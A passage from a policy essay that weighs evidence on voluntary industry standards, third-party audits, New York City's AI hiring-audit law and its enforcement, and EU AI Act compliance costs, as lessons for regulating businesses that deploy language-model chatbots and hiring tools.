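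Like Australia's guardrails, the codes specified what companies should work on but let them set their own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

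King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals with lower spill-reporting limits, so a pound of a substance with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then compared each plant's weighted total with the amount expected from a plant of its size making the same kind of product.

Members' emissions improved more slowly than non-members' by this measure. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look like a success. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore fairly confident that the programme had not sped up improvement, and more cautious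 about whether it had slowed it.

Firms with higher emissions than others in their sector were also more likely to join. They may have wanted help reducing emissions or protection from criticism. This makes it difficult to compare members with non-members fairly, because a dirty plant might improve slowly whether or not its owner is a member.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger separated the programme's effect from differences in the kinds of plants that end up in it by focusing on plants that entered for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. For example, local pressure on Dow's plant in New Jersey might make the company more willing to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme.

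Their working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution relative to output. With a larger sample of 3,278 plants, they later estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants. Emissions across the sample were falling by 4% a year, so this increase equals more than three years of that decline. One weakness of the method is its assumption that staff at one Dow plant, for example, learn nothing useful from a clean-up at another. Another is that the working paper used the number of employees as a stand-in for output because plants' output figures were not public.

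The same researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% on the same baseline. Both estimates indicate a benefit, but its size is very uncertain. A plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people.

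Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Either the programme gave outsiders good reason to think the other firms were safer, or it merely reassured them.

### Outside certification

Independent audits are the obvious remedy for self-assessment. The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, made independent certification mandatory from 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. Accredited firms audited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company had to renew its certificate every three years.

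Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from members and non-members before and after the change to third-party certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

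An early draft of the emissions paper, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), points to two possible reasons why certification did so little. The auditors checked that a company had a management system and was working towards its goals, but the programme set no emissions level for a plant to meet. Government rules also grew to cover 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so many non-members had to do the same things anyway. Comparisons with non-members in later years may therefore understate what the practices themselves achieve.

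In *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025), the American Chemistry Council reported that its members had cut their sulphur-oxide emissions per unit of output by 39% since 2017. This figure compares members only with their own past performance. In the 1990s, the same kind of comparison would have made the programme look more effective than it was.

### ISO 14001

The best evidence that a certified voluntary standard can work comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems. A company that adopts it sets environmental goals, assigns responsibilities, checks its progress and can hire an outside auditor to certify the system. The certificate covers how the company runs its processes, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard.

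Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared certified and uncertified facilities over time and found that the certified ones reduced their emissions more. Toffel (2006) reached the same conclusion by a different method. Vidovic and colleagues call these the two most systematic studies of the question. They report that Potoski, Prakash and Toffel suggest outside audits could make firms keep their commitments even if nobody publishes the results.

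King and co-authors (2005), however, found a weak negative relationship between certification and improvement in emissions. Several early studies that favoured the standard relied on questionnaires, in some cases answered by the same managers who had probably decided to seek the certificate. Even the better studies have to adjust statistically for the fact that companies choose whether to get certified.

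ISO 14001 may have reduced emissions, but Responsible Care's certification did not, even though the chemical association modelled it on ISO 14001. This is possibly because companies usually seek ISO 14001 when their managers or customers want it, whereas every member of the association had to get certified to remain a member. If so, an AI certificate might be most effective at firms that already intend to improve, and a trade body would gain little by requiring it of the rest.

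### When companies kept a promise to police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Texas's AI law similarly protects a business that discovers its own breach. The value of these policies depends on whether companies actually look for problems after promising to.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had volunteered without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

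The first two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of regulatory pressure. Frequent inspections make it likely that someone will notice a broken promise, while a threat aimed at a particular company gives it a reason to promise something quickly so that the regulator will leave it alone. For AI, these results favour a regulator that regularly checks a whole sector over one that sends warning letters to a few firms and accepts their assurances.

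An earlier paper by the same two researchers, reported by Government Executive in *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average. The evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. Regulators also scrutinised the committed facilities less. This saves inspectors' time, but reducing scrutiny too far could make companies less likely to keep their commitments, since close surveillance is one reason they do.

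As with ISO 14001, companies chose whether to commit, and statistical controls cannot completely rule out that the volunteers were about to improve anyway.

### Who pays the auditor

The strongest study is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, at an average price of about 24,000 rupees. Taking all the required measurements usually cost more than that, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

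Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants. They made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
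4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate those repeat readings showed them to be.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new arrangement reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the plant did not pay them. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

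Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced all four together. The audits were compulsory, and the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit one. The trial is good evidence about how to organise an audit but weaker evidence about voluntary standards, because a company that dislikes a strict auditor can leave a voluntary scheme.

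A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate usually chooses and pays its certifier, much as the Gujarati plants chose and paid their auditors. The official bodies that accredit certifiers provide some protection. Gujarat also had safeguards, including technical requirements, re-approval every two years and a limit of three consecutive years with the same client, but its auditors still filed false reports. An AI certification scheme could follow the trial's design by assigning the auditor and having someone else repeat a fifth of the tests with new questions.

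### What carries over to language models

Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, lists three features of effective programmes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. Members face pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, someone impartial checks their compliance, and they have a forum for revising the rules.

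The American nuclear industry had the first two. Joseph Rees examined a programme run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox note that the institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so a careful operator had less to fear from being undercut than the firms in the two-firm example.

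| What helped | Does it hold for organisations that deploy LLMs? |
| --- | --- |
| Regulators inspect members and their competitors | Rarely. Consumer and privacy regulators can investigate, but they do not routinely inspect chatbots |
| The auditor does not depend on the client | Usually not, where the client chooses and pays |
| Members already have good records | Unknown for many, because they have used AI for only a few years |
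| The company suffers from its own failures | Sometimes. A leaked payroll file hurts the retailer; a wrongly refused refund may save it money |
| There are few companies, with a shared reputation | No. Deployers range from banks to florists, and customers are unlikely to blame one for another's chatbot |
| Members can revise the rules | Yes. Australia rewrote its guidance in thirteen months |

These conditions come from a handful of programmes, and no study has tested them on LLM applications. They suggest that a voluntary standard is more likely to work in banking, where supervisors already examine firms, than among small retailers. They also suggest that firms will take more care over security, where failures would hurt them, than over preventing answers that mislead customers in the firm's favour.

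The benefit of a voluntary AI programme would be harder to measure than that of one in the chemical industry. A plant's emissions can be weighed, but there is no agreed unit for the harm a chatbot does. For example, there is no agreed way to compare a wrongly refused A$60 refund with a leaked medical detail or a false assurance that a kettle with a damaged cord is safe.

This problem is not unique to AI. A pound of arsenic is hard to compare with a pound of alcohol, so King and Lenox had to use an existing toxicity scale. Another scale had a correlation of only 0.13 with theirs, where 1 would be perfect agreement, yet it gave the same findings. Researchers could likewise score chatbot errors on several rough scales and check whether their conclusions held on each. For a single type of error, such as a misstated warranty period, they could simply count how often it occurred.

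The lack of records is a bigger obstacle. King and Lenox could do their study because American law required thousands of plants to report on the same chemicals every year, but no comparable law requires deployers to count wrong answers. King and Lenox warned that such an investigation "would be almost impossible" in many industries.

Public chatbots are easier for outsiders to check than factory emissions. Researchers can question a retailer's chatbot and compare its answers with the retailer's published terms. They can test a staff assistant or a tool that ranks job applicants only if the employer gives them access.

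## Whether binding rules change practice, and what they cost

Researchers could judge Responsible Care because American law required chemical plants to report their emissions. New York City has tried to create a similar public record for hiring software through Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city has enforced it since July 2023. The law binds the employers that use the software, not the vendors that build it, so it is the best evidence so far on whether a binding AI rule changes what deployers do.

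### What New York employers must publish

Suppose the appliance retailer opens a shop in Brooklyn and ranks job applicants there with its LLM tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the retailer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for another kind of assessment, but the retailer must provide one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

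The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which makes the ratio for women 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. For tools that score candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

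Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits for using measures that do not match how employers use the tools. If the retailer interviews only the top ten of 200 applicants, for instance, women could be as likely as men to score above the median and still be missing from the top ten.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. A retailer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 complies by publishing that figure, though using the tool may well violate discrimination law.

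### Searching 391 employers' websites

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for employers' audits and notices to candidates as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

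The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. Even so, an audit is of little use to ordinary applicants if trained students struggle to find it in half an hour.

Later counts were higher but still low. Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because some of this software does not rank or screen applicants.

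### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers could therefore use the same software on the same applicants, and only one would need an audit. If an employer says it gives the tool's ranking slightly less weight than the cover letter, the tool falls outside the law, and applicants cannot check whether the employer's claim is true.

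SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, reports that an earlier version covered most such tools and that the drafters changed the scope late. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wrote to employers for the Cornell study. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law. It might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is outside the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. The rate of compliance therefore depends on a number nobody knows:

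| Share of the 267 employers that the law covers | Share of covered employers that posted an audit, if all 14 are covered |
| --- | --- |
| 5.2% | 100% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |

The audits that employers publish probably make the tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. In a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market fail that rule, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

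Those clients had a reason not to publish a low ratio, because it could become evidence in a discrimination case, which could cost more than the fine for publishing nothing. Wright and colleagues put that fine at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, though the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

Averages can also hide bias. The city lets a vendor pool data from several employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the official guidance does not distinguish a ratio for all jobs together from a ratio for each position. A tool that favours men for warehouse jobs and women for sales jobs could have an overall ratio close to 1.

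The law has changed some employers' conduct. One company told the Cornell team that it has stopped using AI hiring tools for jobs in New York but still uses them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes employers retreating from these tools. Nobody knows whether this has reduced discrimination, because human recruiters can be biased too and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for them.

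### How the city enforced it

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and has mostly waited for complaints. By September 2024 it had received none. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found two complaints for the period from July 2023 to June 2025, according to Hoodline (2026).

This is partly because applicants rarely know that software has ranked them. Complaining was also difficult. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

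DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. DCWP had taken the names from lists of employers whose audits researchers had already found online, so it checked employers that had at least tried to comply and left out the hundreds that had posted nothing.

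Six months before the Comptroller's report, Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then ran DCWP, explained to the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

Wright and colleagues write that the law does not let DCWP investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that DCWP may but rarely does. The Comptroller is probably right, since DCWP reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints and defended its approach by citing a lack of resources.

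DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, get technical help from the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect a crackdown, but these refusals are evidence against one.

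### A new commissioner

Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since taken over DCWP. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff, has a new research and analytics division, and counts automated decisions among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools and customer-service chatbots. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes Levine's strategy as enforcing existing laws while strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies.

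In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the New York City Council also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees. A separate bill would create an office with an online portal for complaints about AI. There are no figures yet on whether more employers have posted audits since Levine arrived.

DCWP has proposed a rule on AI chatbots too, and the council is considering a package of AI bills. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the bills' definitions could cover ordinary customer-service software. He adds that businesses cannot estimate the cost of complying with standards that nobody has written yet. This complaint is fair, and EU firms waiting for harmonised standards could make it too.

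### The EU and South Korea so far

There is much less evidence on the EU's AI Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service dates the start of general enforcement to 2 August 2026, though most of the chapter on penalties had applied since August 2025. No fine against a deployer is publicly known. Four months is too short for the lack of fines to mean much, especially since the duties for hiring tools do not start until December 2027.

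The governance rules have applied since August 2025, but national authorities were late to set up supervision. No EU-wide figures show how many inspectors the authorities now have or how many chatbots they have examined.

There is also no published measurement of how many chatbots tell customers they are AI. A team like the Cornell students could fairly easily get one by opening the chat windows of 500 shops and recording whether a notice appears before the first exchange. Null compliance would be a smaller problem than in New York, because the duty does not depend on how much weight a manager gives the chatbot's answers. Some cases would still be unclear, such as a chat window with a human replying.

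The AI Act also handles the hiring loophole better, because it classifies a ranking tool mainly by its intended purpose. Wright and colleagues recommend much the same change for New York.

South Korea's law is still in its grace period, so it is too early to tell whether penalties change behaviour. There is also no known count of how many Korean businesses label their AI services.

### What compliance is supposed to cost

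When it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the European Commission estimated the cost of the high-risk rules for a system that costs about €170,000 to develop.

| Cost | Who pays | Commission's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting the requirements | Provider | €6,000–€7,000 per system |
| Verifying that the system meets them | Provider | €3,000–€7,500 per system |
| Human oversight | Deployer | €5,000–€8,000 a year |

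Together these come to between €14,000 and €22,500 in the first year. Some reports attribute to the Commission a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, which must include further costs or rest on different assumptions. The study that the Commission ordered from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost, for a provider with none of the required practices in place. The Commission's own figures are lower largely because it expected firms to be doing much of this work already.

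Oversight is the main cost for a deployer that buys its tool. If a vendor spends €14,500 on compliance and sells the tool to 100 retailers, each retailer's share is €145. An oversight budget of €5,000 to €8,000 a year pays for three to five hours of a manager's time a week at €30 an hour. That is plenty for a retailer that fills a few vacancies a month, but far too little for one that receives thousands of applications.

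Small firms that build their own tools have a bigger problem. The CEPS study estimated that a new quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of EU technology rules, used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) to argue that a single high-risk system could cost a small firm up to €400,000. The CEPS researchers replied that his estimate applied only to a firm with no quality management. Even if the true cost is a quarter of Mueller's figure, a 50-person retailer would be foolish to build its own ranking tool, so the rules favour buying from an established vendor.

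All these numbers are forecasts from before ChatGPT, and nobody has yet measured what deployers spend. The forecasts also have little bearing on the warranty assistant, which is not high-risk.

Postponing the high-risk rules favoured firms that had waited over firms that had prepared. By the Commission's figures, a deployer that waited avoided 16 months of oversight costs, or roughly €6,700 to €10,700, while one that had already hired and trained people got no legal benefit from doing so. No survey has measured how many firms had prepared early. Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk rules excessive, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that Brussels only bought time. Both firms that prepared early and firms that wanted lighter rules may therefore feel let down. Deployers may also reasonably expect the December 2027 deadline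 to be postponed again, which gives them a reason to keep waiting.

### What happened after the EU's data-protection law

Better evidence on costs comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to apply in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave the market and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

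The drop in new apps matters most to Janssen and colleagues' argument. Developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so when fewer apps launch, some future hits are lost along with the failures. Using a model of the app market, they estimate that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. They do not put a value on privacy, so the estimate does not show whether the law did more harm than good overall.

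Other studies found smaller but similar effects. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% just after the law took effect, and that the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. Websites mostly kept the large vendors, such as Google. *Data, Privacy Law and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) found that European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones because of the law. The law's supporters wanted firms to keep less personal data, though a business might consider that a drawback.

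These findings probably apply best to vendors of high-risk tools. Like app developers, these vendors have to pay for compliance before they know whether the product will sell, and cautious customers may prefer a large supplier. The number of small companies selling hiring software in the EU could well fall after December 2027.

The GDPR findings carry over less well to deployers under the AI Act. Almost any app that handles personal data has duties under the GDPR, whereas the AI Act's expensive duties cover a short list of uses. A shop that drops its warranty assistant loses a convenience but stays in business. Some withdrawals would also be beneficial if the tools withdrawn could not pass a bias test.

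### What enforcement has made companies change

Data-protection law has also changed how companies use AI. From June 2020, the Australian discount chain Kmart used facial recognition in 28 shops to scan everyone who walked in and catch people making fraudulent refund claims. In July 2022 the privacy regulator opened an investigation, and Kmart switched the system off. The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled in September 2025 that Kmart had broken the Privacy Act and ordered it not to repeat the practice.

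The timing suggests that the investigation stopped the face scanning, but the consumer group Choice had exposed the system a month earlier, and the bad publicity alone may have been enough. The ruling also took more than three years. Ending the scans benefited every customer whose face would otherwise have been scanned, few of whom would have sued.

Regulators have also changed a language-model service. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI both developed the model and ran the service, so it could make changes that an ordinary deployer could not.

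Both regulators used general law, and both dealt with personal data rather than wrong answers. Nobody has added up the benefits of such cases, so it is hard to compare them with the costs. The warranty example from the discussion of Australian law illustrates the comparison. The A$5,000 test was not financially worthwhile for the retailer, but it could have saved customers up to A$14,400 a year, so requiring it could still be worthwhile.

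### Poor enforcement or a poor idea

Supporters of binding rules can reply that New York's results reflect how little the city enforced its law. Their best evidence is the Gujarat experiment, where compulsory audits became far more truthful after the regulator changed how it ran them. Anyone who had looked only at the old arrangement might have concluded that compulsory audits do not work.

Sceptics answer that legislators choose how a law will be enforced when they write it. New York's council relied on complaints from people who rarely know they have grounds to complain. It let employers decide how much weight they give a tool, created no central register of audits, and assigned enforcement to an agency without expertise or extra money. Better inspectors could find more unposted audits, but they would still have to prove that a manager gave the tool's ranking more weight than the covering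 letter.

The sceptics are right that a law should be judged with the budget and powers it has. Otherwise its supporters could blame enforcement for every failure, much as supporters of voluntary standards could blame customers and insurers for applying too little pressure. But the New York evidence counts against disclosure laws that leave their scope to employers. It is much weaker evidence about rules with a clear scope that outsiders can check, such as a requirement to put a notice on a chatbot.

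Levine's DCWP may help distinguish between the two explanations, because it has more staff to enforce the same law. If many more employers post audits, weak enforcement was probably the main problem. If most respond by saying that the law does not cover their tools, the council will need to rewrite the definition.
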